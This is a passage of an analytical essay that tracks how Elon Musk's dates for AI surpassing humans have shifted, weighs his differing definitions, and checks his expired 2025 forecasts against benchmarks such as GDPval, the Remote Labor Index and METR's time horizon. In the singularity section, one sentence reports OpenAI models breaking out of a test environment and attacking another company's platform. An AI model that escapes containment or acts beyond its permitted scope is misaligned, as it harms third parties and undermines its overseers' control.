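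In June 2026 Peter Diamandis, who hosts the Moonshots podcast, posted that the size of the human population had always limited human genius. Musk replied that AI "probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 years", according to *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The headline gave only the longer figure, whereas several outlets in 2017 had reported only the nearer end of his range. In July he gave The Economist an estimate of about five years.

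| When | What Musk said | Date named | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | "By 2029", "probably" | 2029 | 5.8 |
| 8 April 2024 | "probably exceed all humans in 5 years" | April 2029 | 5 |
| Late October 2024 | "probably three years" after AI can do anything a human can | October 2028 to October 2029 | 4 to 5 |
| December 2024 | "maybe all humans by 2027/2028"; almost certain by 2030 | 2027 or 2028; 2030 | About 3 to 4; about 6 |
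| 6 January 2026 | "all humans combined" by 2030 | 2030 | 5 |
| 22 January 2026 | "probably by 2030 or 2031, call it five years" | 2030 or 2031 | 4.9 to 5.9 |
| June 2026 | "4 or 5 years" | June 2030 to June 2031 | 4 to 5 |
| July 2026 | About five years | About July 2031 | About 5 |

The gap between Musk's dates for AI beating one person and beating all humans has stayed fairly steady. It was four years in the March 2024 post, three in Riyadh, two or three that December, and about four at Davos. He seems to get the second date by adding a few years to the first, as he did openly in Riyadh. If so, a delay in the first date also delays the second, and the second delay may not be separate evidence that his forecasts run late.

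### Working out the drift

Tangen's interview and Davos make a good pair for measuring drift. Musk talked about AI smarter than any one human both times, and he gave a nearer and a later date each time. They were 654 days apart, or 1.79 years. The nearer date moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026:

drift of the nearer date = 1.00 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 0.56

The later date moved from 8 April 2026 to the end of 2027, which is 1.73 years:

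drift of the later date = 1.73 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 0.97

So for each year that passed, the nearer date moved back by nearly seven months and the later date by almost the whole year.

The 0.97 figure depends on taking "within two years" literally. If Musk meant some time in 2026, as BusinessLIVE's paraphrase allows, his later date was the end of 2026. In that case the date moved by only one year, and both drifts are 0.56.

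The 0.56 for the nearer date is probably too low, however, because it compares a best guess with a hopeful case. In April 2024 Musk gave the end of 2025 as his guess for when it would happen, but at Davos he gave the end of 2026 only as when it *might* happen. His best guess at Davos was presumably some time in 2027.

His testimony in April 2026 avoids this problem, since he again gave a best guess, in nearly the same words. It came 750 days after the Tangen interview, or 2.05 years, and the date had moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027:

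drift = 2.00 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.97

The drift is 0.94 when measured from the March 2024 post instead. Both values are close to 1, which would mean that the predicted date stays equally far away as time passes. The end of Musk's "next year" was 632 days away in April 2024 and 612 days away in April 2026.

This comparison also strengthens Marcus's case against Musk, which rested on two differently worded forecasts. Musk had moved the date of the same forecast from 2025 to 2027 in court, four months before Marcus wrote.

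Extending the calculation to the all-fields forecast gives similar numbers, but they mean less because the event changed.

| Comparison | Years between | Nearer date moved | Drift | Later date moved | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human: Tangen to Davos | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.73 | 0.97 |
| One human: Tangen to court testimony | 2.05 | 2.00 | 0.97 | No later date given | |
| Tangen to the all-fields forecast | 2.46 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 2.73 | 1.11 |
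| All humans: March 2024 to Davos | 1.86 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 2.00 | 1.07 |

The March 2024 post gave a single date, 2029, for AI to surpass all humans, so the last row measures from 2029 to each of the two years Musk named at Davos. Musk said this was five years away in April 2024 and again at Davos, and about five years away in July 2026. His forecast date therefore moved later by about one year for each year that passed, a drift of about 1.

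The single-human date moved in jumps, which these averages don't show. From March to December 2024, Musk kept predicting the end of 2025, allowing for the round numbers he gave in Riyadh, and in June 2025 he still thought 2025 was possible. The drift was about 0 for most of that time. Between December 2024 and April 2026, the date moved two years, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, a drift of about 1.5.

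The nearer date has again held steady since April 2026. Musk named 2027 in court, then the end of 2027 in both August and September. This is weak evidence that he will keep to it, because he also kept to the end of 2025 for most of a year and dropped it only when it was a few months away. The latest date he allows has already moved from the end of 2027, given at Davos, to 2028 in September, though the two forecasts word the event differently.

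Musk's date for AI surpassing all humans combined also moved unevenly. Between December 2024 and Davos, it moved three years later in about thirteen months, from 2027 or 2028 to 2030 or 2031. Some of that shift reflects his change in wording from "maybe" to "probably", so the drift of about 2.7 years per year overstates the delay. The date barely moved between Davos and June 2026.

### Which way the timeline has moved

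The headings and phrases that describe Musk's timeline as shrinking fit his forecasts up to 2024, apart from the reversal between 2020 and 2022. Mehta's list begins with his 2017 range of 2030 to 2040. If that forecast is comparable to the one he gave Tangen, the drift over those seven years was about −0.7 measured from 2030 and −2.1 measured from 2040.

In March 2024, Musk named 2025 as the year AI would be smarter than any one human. He has not named a clearly earlier year since, and every time he has changed the year, he has moved it later.

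The phrase is slightly more accurate if "timeline" means the wait rather than the date. Between the Tangen interview and the reply to Chollet, the wait until the nearer date fell from about 21 months to about 15, but the wait until the later date grew from 24 months to 27.

It also fails on that reading between Davos and September, the last two entries on Mehta's list. In January the nearer date was about eleven months away, and in September it was about fifteen. The wait until the later date also grew by four months, because Musk had moved both dates a year later in eight months.

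Some reports correctly noted that Musk's dates had moved later. Gizmodo pointed out in December 2025 that his forecast of AGI by 2026 followed one of AGI by 2025. PPC Land (2026) instead compared him with other forecasters, calling his Davos dates an acceleration "from previous industry forecasts". His dates can be earlier than the industry's and still be later than his own previous ones.

A better argument for the shrinking timeline is that Musk is now forecasting a harder event. If beating every field takes much more than being smarter than any one person, he may be more optimistic in September 2026 than he was in 2024, even though he has named a later year. But at Davos and in court, he also moved his date for the original event, AI smarter than any human, from 2025 to 2026 or 2027.

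## What counts as AI surpassing humans in each forecast

Musk has used at least seven wordings since 2023 to describe AI surpassing humans. Whether "beat all fields" is a harder target than "smarter than any one human" depends on which humans AI has to beat, and at what. An AI that met some of these targets would automatically meet others, but a few that sound alike are independent, so an AI could meet one without meeting another.

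### Which claims imply which

In a hypothetical world with three people and three fields, Ana scores 95 in mathematics, Ben scores 95 in law, and Chen scores 95 in medicine. Each of them scores 40 in the other two fields. An AI that scores 80 in every field has a total of 240, against 175 for each person. By most ways of counting, it is smarter than any one of them, even though it comes second in every field.

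If the AI scored 96 in everything, it would beat all three fields and all three people. Beating all fields implies being smarter than any one human, but an AI could be smarter than any one human without beating all fields. The gap between these two standards is far wider with thousands of fields. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay, argues that no human has the intelligence of an AI at top-expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks, and that only a large group of top experts would have it between them.

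Musk set a harder target in September 2026 than in April 2024, but not a new one. Twice in 2023 he forecast AI smarter than any human "at anything", which is nearly the same as beating all fields if "anything" means everything. The all-fields date is about half a year earlier than the one he gave in July 2023 and one to two years later than the one he gave at DealBook that November. Even for this harder event, then, the direction of the drift depends on which 2023 forecast one starts from. The drift is about −0.17 from July 2023, while from DealBook it is 0.39 to the end of 2027 and 0.74 to the end of 2028.

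"At anything" could also mean "at something", a much weaker standard that chess programs met in the 1990s. Musk's examples at DealBook (the novel, the physics and the new technology) don't quite rule out this reading, because he joined them with "or" in Rev's transcript. He probably meant all three, but a defender of the forecast could claim that one is enough.

Musk wrote "Capable of doing anything a human with a computer can do" around October 2025, when he put the chance of Grok 5 reaching AGI at 10 per cent. The phrase makes more sense as his definition of AGI than as a claim about Grok 5, because he would hardly promise that ability in a model he thought had so little chance of reaching AGI. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026) treated it as a claim about Grok 5.

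An AI that met the digital-work forecast of August 2026 would also meet this earlier standard, since doing everything digital superhumanly well includes doing it as well as a person. If the comparison is with an ordinary office worker, an AI could meet the October standard by handling tasks such as expenses as well as that worker does, without being superhuman at anything or making discoveries in physics.

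Musk's digital-work forecast in August explicitly excluded work that involves "shaping atoms". His all-fields forecast three weeks later named the same year but had no exclusions. The first forecast doesn't imply the second, because surgery, archaeology and plumbing require physical work. However, Musk was answering Chollet, whose examples were sciences, so he may have meant only intellectual fields.

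One of his remarks from July 2026 supports that reading. Bersin reports in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years* that Musk gave The Economist a five-year estimate for AI surpassing all humans combined, and also said there "really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", except perhaps being human. If the five-year estimate also applies to that second claim, he expected AI to be better at everything around 2031. Two months later, he expected it to beat all fields by 2028 at the latest. Either "fields" covers less than everything, or he had brought the date forward by about three years without mentioning it.

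In June 2026 Musk forecast AI smarter than humans "in every way, including in innovation". This forecast is about ability, whereas the digital-work forecast is about getting work done. A system might reason better than any accountant and still lose track of an audit in its third week. If persistence is part of being smart, the June forecast covers the digital one too, but Musk didn't say whether he meant that.

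| Wording | Whom AI must match or beat | What follows if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than any one human | Each person, taken overall | None of the others |
| Smarter than the smartest human at anything | The best person at each thing | Smarter than any one human; beats all fields, if "anything" means everything |
| Anything a human with a computer can do | A person at a computer, perhaps an ordinary one | Nothing superhuman |
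| Anything digital at a superhuman level | The best people at computer work | Anything a human with a computer can do |
| Smarter in every way, including innovation | People in every mental ability | Smarter than any one human |
| Beats all fields | Probably the best people in each field | Smarter than any one human; most digital work |
| Exceeds all humans combined | Humanity | Depends on the measure |

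The entry for "beats all fields" includes only *most* digital work because a field contains many tasks. AI could outperform radiologists overall and still be worse at some of their tasks.

### A prover of theorems that can't do office work

Take a system that proves famous theorems but can't reliably drive a car or get through a month of ordinary office work.

| Wording | Does the system satisfy it? |
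|---|---|
| Smarter than any one human | Arguable: yes if the hardest reasoning decides it, no if overall competence does |
| Smarter than the smartest human at anything | Only if "anything" means "something" |
| Anything a human with a computer can do | No, because of the office work |
| Anything digital at a superhuman level | No, for the same reason |
| Smarter in every way, including innovation | No, though a new proof is an innovation |
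| Beats all fields | No, though it has a claim to mathematics |
| Exceeds all humans combined | No by ability; by hardware, neither theorems nor driving matter |

Teaching the system to drive would change none of these answers, but teaching it office work and the other jobs people do at computers would change the third to yes and might settle the first. Failure at routine work is therefore a more serious objection to most of Musk's forecasts than failure at driving, although his critics talk more about cars.

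The "arguable" in the first row matters most because Musk has used that row's wording more often than any other. He could say this system fulfills his forecast and a critic could disagree, even if they agreed on everything it can do.

### Machines, bodies and exams

Musk's forecasts are about "AI", which could mean a single system or all systems taken together. If it means all of them, AI could beat all fields with a different specialised program for each. In the complaint that opened his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, however, Musk called programs such as the chess machine Deep Blue "one-trick-ponies" whose intelligence was not general (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*). By that standard, a single system, or at least a team of systems that divides up the work by itself, would have to beat every field.

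Professional definitions of AGI differ on the same points. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has listed several together. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 Google DeepMind paper describes five levels of AGI, the lowest of which only matches unskilled people, and it considers non-physical tasks. Under a 1997 definition, AGI must be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A system may well need a body to meet the OpenAI and 1997 definitions.

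In his complaint, Musk relied mostly on exam scores as evidence. He cited GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate schools, and 77 per cent on an advanced sommelier exam. A person who passes the bar can usually also keep a file in order and remember what a client wanted, but a model's score doesn't guarantee those other abilities. Nor does a good score on a sommelier exam mean that a model can taste wine. The Decoder noted that GPT-4 did badly on other reasoning benchmarks, such as GAIA.

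Judging AI by completed work avoids this problem but can still set a strange standard. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fortune (2026) reported that Fridman's definition involved building a company worth $1 billion, and Huang added that Fridman hadn't required it to stay that valuable. Anyone can check a valuation, but few AI researchers accept the definition, because building a successful business might not take the whole range of human abilities.

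### All humans combined

It isn't clear how to add up the intelligence of eight billion people. IQ scores can't be added together, because they rank people against each other. One could instead measure the intellectual work people finish in a year, or what humanity can achieve by cooperating, as it does in science. These are different quantities. A billion copies of a competent clerk might do more paperwork than humanity without making one discovery, while a single machine better than everybody at everything would still be limited in how much work it could finish in a day.

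Musk's wording has shifted among these ideas. In Riyadh in 2024, he spoke of what all humans can "do combined", which is about achievement. Ratnam (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity*, reported that his June 2026 forecast was about the "sum of human intelligence". His October 2025 post referred to "all humans and computers combined". Taken literally, that standard is impossible for AI to meet, because AI runs on some of those computers and would have to be smarter than a group that includes itself.

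The most concrete version is the total "sentient compute" of his April 2024 forecast to Tangen. "Sentient" usually means able to feel. Business Insider guessed that he meant AI thinking and acting independently. "Compute" is processing power, and with that word the forecast becomes one about hardware. If one human brain is worth *k* AI chips, AI passes humanity when

number of AI chips > 8 billion × *k*

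There is no agreed value for *k*, but if growth is fast enough, the choice has little effect on the forecast date. At the rate Musk described to Tangen, tenfold every nine months, getting *k* wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by only 27 months. This makes the forecast easy to date, but it no longer measures intelligence, because the inequality holds whatever the chips are used for.

Musk himself had given a good argument against this measure at the launch of xAI, when he complained that ten megawatts of processors couldn't write a better novel than one person. Measured by power, those processors were already equal to a million people.

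### The lawsuit that called GPT-4 AGI

A San Francisco court stamped Musk's complaint against OpenAI on 29 February 2024. In it, Musk alleged that "on information and belief, GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm", when GPT-4 had been on the market for almost a year. Thirteen days later, however, he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.

The allegation mattered legally because Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI. Musk argued that the board, reshaped after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, would have every reason never to decide that it had. He therefore asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", which would put GPT-4 outside the licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, while conceding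 that it wasn't clear what Q* was.

"On information and belief" is legal wording for something the plaintiff believes without knowing it first-hand. Musk's evidence also fell short of the allegation. Besides the exam scores, he cited Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. He also quoted OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to be autonomous and to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When he applied that definition to GPT-4, he changed "most economically valuable work" to "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks" and dropped the autonomy requirement.

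He was also inconsistent within the document. He claimed in one paragraph that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI", but in a later one that it had become a for-profit business "shortly before achieving the very milestone" it existed to achieve.

Some of the conflict between the complaint and Musk's forecasts comes from different definitions. In the complaint, Musk described AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human" and called GPT-4 better at reasoning than *average* humans. In his April forecast to Tangen, the standard was the *smartest* human. A machine can beat the average person in 2023 and the smartest in 2025, so the two statements are compatible. His "Next year" to Kilpatrick in May is harder to reconcile with the complaint because he gave no definition.

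Because lawyers wrote the complaint to win a contract dispute, it is weaker evidence of what Musk believed than an interview would be. But it does show how far he could loosen his definition of AGI when it helped him to say that AGI had arrived.

No court has ruled on GPT-4. Musk refiled the suit in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland found that he had sued too late. The judge immediately accepted their advisory verdict. Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors didn't rule on the merits, which by then concerned whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. Musk said he would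 appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the Free Press Journal reported.

In the dispute he opened by alleging that AGI already existed, Musk ended up testifying, in April, that it was still ahead.

### "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived"

For most of 2026, up to November, Musk had also been announcing another milestone, the singularity. People use the term to mean either the point at which AI speeds up its own development or the point at which it far exceeds human intelligence. On the Moonshots podcast in early January, he said that "we have entered" it and called it "a point of no return", according to LaPresse (2026). Electrek (2026) quoted him as calling 2026 "the year of the Singularity".

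On 31 January, Musk made a more modest claim, writing "Just the very early stages of the singularity" in response to a post about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (Fortune, 2026). In late July he went back to "We are in the Singularity", replying to a post about recent AI advances. These included an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's platform, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted a fuller version of Musk's reply that began "AI is already superhuman at many things". Altman had just made a similar announcement.

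Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had been pursuing a task people gave them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Gary Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* makes the more basic objection that none of the executives had defined the singularity. It cites a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and would then design still better machines. Good's standard is high, and close to Musk's forecast that AI will "beat all fields."

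On 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted by Mint). He was replying to Liv Boeree, who had joked that the zeros of a nineteenth-century function now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. According to El Cronista, he named no model and offered no evidence in the post, but the day before he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence.

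Musk has a good case, because mathematicians had failed to solve the hypothesis for 167 years, and solving it surpasses the best humans at something they care about a great deal. He had already named the problem at the xAI launch in 2023, so he did not pick the example after the fact. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a broader argument on the same day as Musk's post. Mint reported that Wang thought the proof showed machines becoming smarter than the world's best experts. In his view, AI has yet to surpass people in other fields because it lacks specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments, and no longer because it lacks intelligence.

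If Wang is right, AI should surpass humans in the remaining fields fairly quickly. But specialised knowledge and experiments are a large part of any field, so an AI that reasons brilliantly about chemistry still hasn't beaten the field if it can't run experiments. The proof was also joint work between Claude and Alpöge, an expert mathematician, so it shows a little less than Musk's forecasts require of AI alone.

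Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, noted the lack of a driverless car in his reply, but his stronger point was about how much data AI needs to learn. In the full post, which NDTV (2026) printed, he contrasted a teenager's 20 hours of practice with the "billions of hours of training data" that companies like Musk's have. For LeCun, intelligence includes learning new things from little experience, and he considers a child or even a cat far better at this than current AI. Even a very hard mathematical proof would not show that an AI can learn this way.

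Users on X made reasonable objections to LeCun's comparison. One pointed out that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Another wrote that driverless taxis were already carrying passengers and driving better than people, whether or not they counted as "level 5", the industry's term for driving without human help in all conditions. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because few parents would say their child could drive in all conditions after 20 hours.

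LeCun has at least been consistent. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* reported that in April 2024, responding to the forecast Musk gave Tangen, he argued that if AI were smarter than humans, it could learn to drive in under a day. But no achievement in mathematics, medicine or law could meet that standard. He also called language models a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with what one of them has since helped to prove.

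If Musk still defined superintelligence as he did in July 2023, "smarter than any human, at anything", then his post claimed that the all-fields forecast had come true a year early, though his evidence covers one field. In June 2026 he had also predicted that AI would be "unequivocally smarter than humans in every way" within a year or two, and five months later he called something that had already arrived "unequivocal". If he meant the same thing both times, he was claiming that this forecast had also come true early.

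More likely, Musk was using "super intelligence" to mean AI that exceeds the best humans at some things, which would leave the all-fields forecast open. His earlier declarations support this reading, because he continued to place harder milestones in the future after making them. He declared the singularity in early January, then said at Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year. He declared it again in July, then made both the digital-work and the all-fields forecasts. The November post doesn't withdraw or replace the dates of 2027 and 2028, so he should still be held to them.

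### A test for "beat all fields"

Mehta noted that if "beating" a field only meant becoming an essential tool in it, the change would already be under way. A test of the forecast has to rule out that meaning and settle the other ambiguities before anyone knows the result. The terms below are one way to do this, and they mostly resolve doubts in Musk's favour.

- An independent body takes a standard list of academic and professional fields and draws 30 at random.
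- In each field, experts who have no stake in the result write 20 assignments, each about a month of real work, such as a research project, a legal case or an excavation plan with its analysis.
- One AI system, or one team of systems with a fixed budget, does every assignment with no human help after the briefing. Where the work needs hands, it may direct technicians, who follow instructions and contribute no ideas.
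- Leading practitioners do the same assignments with ordinary software but without AI models.
- Judges compare the results without knowing which is which. AI beats a field if they prefer its work in at least 11 of the 20 assignments.
- AI must beat all 30 fields with a system that exists by 31 December 2027 for the main date, or by 31 December 2028 for the fallback.

Practitioners work without AI models because Musk, at DealBook, treated people with machines as a higher bar. The technicians keep the test from becoming a test of robots, which he may not have meant to include. Anyone who thinks he did could rerun the test without the technicians and report both results.

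Thirty randomly chosen fields are enough to detect a large exception, but they could miss a rare one. If people still led in one field in ten, the sample would include at least one of those fields about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If people led in only one field in a hundred, the sample would include none of those fields about 74 per cent of the time.

The bar of 11 out of 20 is stricter than it looks because AI has to clear it in all 30 fields. A system with an 80 per cent chance of winning each assignment would pass the whole test about 92 per cent of the time. A system only as good as the experts would have a 41 per cent chance of passing in any one field and almost no chance of passing in all 30. Raising the bar to 15 would be a mistake, because the system that wins 80 per cent of the time would then nearly always fail in at least one field by bad luck.

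Even when the tasks are fixed, the result can depend on who judges them. Writing about his ten challenges in the summer of 2026, Marcus counted no more than two that AI could do. On 2 September, in his post on the digital-work forecast, he put the number at "approximately zero". The two counts are barely compatible, and a bet shouldn't depend on such a loose count by one of the bettors. Microsoft and OpenAI had the same problem and changed their agreement in October 2025. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an independent expert panel must now verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, although how the panel should decide remains a hard question.

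The 600 assignments would take a few hundred experts a combined 50 years of working time. An AI company owner who is confident of the answer could afford that, but it would be expensive for a critic who writes a newsletter.

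## The deadlines that expired by the end of 2025

The deadlines for two of Musk's forecasts had passed by the end of 2025. In July 2020 he said AI would become "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, which put the deadline in late July 2025. In March, April and December 2024 he said AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025, and in May 2024 he predicted AGI for the same year. These four statements are best counted as one forecast rather than four misses, because they would very likely have come true or failed together.

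By September 2025 Musk was predicting AGI for 2026 instead, which is strong evidence that it did not yet exist. That December, Gizmodo joked that AGI could still "magically" appear in the few weeks left.

The tests below show roughly how far AI fell short of what he predicted. The scores are from late 2025, and newer models have since scored higher.

### July 2025: "vastly smarter than humans"

On 9 July 2025, about two weeks before the 2020 forecast ran out, xAI demonstrated Grok 4, its new model. Musk called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" (Fortune, 2025). Even if he was right, graduate students are still in training, and being ahead of most of them does not make a model "vastly smarter than humans".

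Later that month, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest gives school students six very hard problems worth seven points each, and about a tenth of them won gold. The olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists chosen by OpenAI marked each of its answers, according to Courthouse News.

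But five students got full marks. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted that both AI systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which only six of the 630 contestants solved.

AI did even better at programming contests. OpenAI announced in August that its system had outscored all but five of the 330 contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. In September it announced that its AI had solved all 12 problems from the university world finals, where the best human team solved 11.

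These results are remarkable, but contest problems are short and have answers that a judge can check. The AI systems also lost to five teenagers at school-level mathematics in the month of the deadline, which a system vastly smarter than humans would not have done. Boys Who Cried AI, the archive of AI predictions, also lists the 2020 forecast as incorrect because AI exceeded people on many narrow tests without reaching general intelligence.

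AI had improved again by December, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that the company's new model scored 40.3 per cent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and 14.6 per cent on the hardest tier. The model also fixed 55.6 per cent of the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real programming projects.

### Office work with clear instructions

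GDPval, a test built by OpenAI, compares AI with professionals at their own work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had really done, such as a sales presentation or a spreadsheet, and a task took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other people in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. (The blinding wasn't perfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.)

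In the first results, published in autumn 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. On 11 December OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, made up of 49.8 per cent outright wins and 21.1 per cent ties. The professional won the other 29.1 per cent. A more expensive version, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60 per cent outright.

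This is the best evidence from 2025 in Musk's favour. Nobody is qualified in 44 occupations, but one model could compete with qualified people across that range. If being smarter than any one human means having more total ability, that breadth could be enough.

But GDPval made the work easier for AI than an office would. Each task came with complete instructions and the right files, and the model had one attempt and could not ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to people, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. A model did worse when they gave it less context. The model's work was also compared with that of one experienced professional, not the best in the field, whereas Musk had told Tangen that AI would be smarter than the smartest human.

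AI scored much lower on a harder test of office work. *APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor, tested AI on tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 24 per cent of them at the first attempt, just ahead of GPT-5.2. Each task takes an expert only about two hours, but the AI has to find what it needs among files that include other clients' business and half-finished projects.

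The 24 per cent and the 70.9 per cent aren't on the same scale. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that Mercor's task writers used AI models to help make the tasks harder, and that an AI marks each answer against a checklist instead of comparing it with a person's answer. A human banker might miss items on the checklist too. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a good part of GPT-5.2's GDPval score came from being given the right files.

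### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete a whole job that a client would pay for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying examples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, video games and music. Each has the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

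An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

The best agent in October 2025, a Chinese-built system called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects acceptably, an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five (2.1 per cent), and GPT-5 completed four. At the prices the freelancers had charged, Grok 4's acceptable work was worth $858 out of a possible $143,991.

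Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 35.7 per cent and corrupt or empty files in 17.6 per cent. The failures included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. AI did well at making sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

Part of the problem was how the agents were set up. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a $30 limit on the cost of running the AI for each project, and Brand and Burnham report that the agents originally had only an hour and little of the relevant software. The test's developers later installed more programs and allowed much more time. With those improvements, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025, still completed 4 per cent of the projects.

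GPT-5.2 had just matched or beaten professionals on most GDPval tasks, but it completed 2.5 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By July 2026 the best model had reached 15.8 per cent.

These numbers fairly measure how much of the freelance market AI could take over. They are a less fair test of the forecast about a single human, because no freelancer could do all 240 projects either. A sound engineer might finish the audio work but fail at every floor plan, and most people without a relevant trade would probably score close to zero.

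How the AI failed is therefore better evidence than its score. Someone who can't animate can still tell an eight-second video from an eight-minute one, and would usually notice an empty file before sending it to a client. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their own work, particularly when checking meant looking at or interacting with what they had made.

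### Software tasks and the time horizon

METR's time horizon describes how long a task AI can handle, measured by the time the task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI model on the same tasks and then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

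chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

Here *a* reflects the model's general ability, and *b* is how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50 per cent when log *t* = *a* ÷ *b*, and this value of *t* is the 50 per cent time horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The two hours are the expert's time, and AI usually finishes far sooner. The model's chance of success also varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

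Grok 4's horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes. The longest horizon METR had published by the end of 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, but the margin of error ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours because METR had too few long tasks to be more precise. After adding more long tasks, METR (2026) revised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes if it had to succeed four times out of five.

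The half-day horizon was for skilled programming, which most people can't do at all. Horizons for other kinds of work were much shorter. A post by one of METR's researchers (METR, 2026) put the horizon 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve seeing and operating a computer screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon for such tasks would have been about three to seven minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

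The time horizon also doesn't clearly show whether AI was ahead of people even at software. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, so the AI's 50 per cent success rate shouldn't be compared with an assumed 100 per cent for humans. But the people METR timed were new to each project, and its researcher expects that the best engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would have been faster.

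### A verdict for each reading

| Reading of the forecast | Result at its deadline | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI vastly smarter than humans (July 2020) | Missed | Five students outscored the best AI at the mathematics olympiad |
| AI smarter than the smartest human at everything | Missed | People had completed all 240 freelance projects, and the best agent completed very few |
| AI smarter than each person, taken overall | Missed, unless only well-specified desk work counts | AI failed at things that ordinary adults do |
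| AGI, not defined (May 2024) | Missed | In December 2025 Musk himself was placing it in 2026 or later |
| AI better than nearly everyone at *some* tasks | Came true | The mathematics and programming contests |

The forecast in the third row is the hardest to judge. In December 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably "superset" the intelligence of any single human. A superset contains everything in the smaller set, so taken literally, the forecast fails if a person can do even one thing that AI can't. By that standard, no system had surpassed even an ordinary adult.

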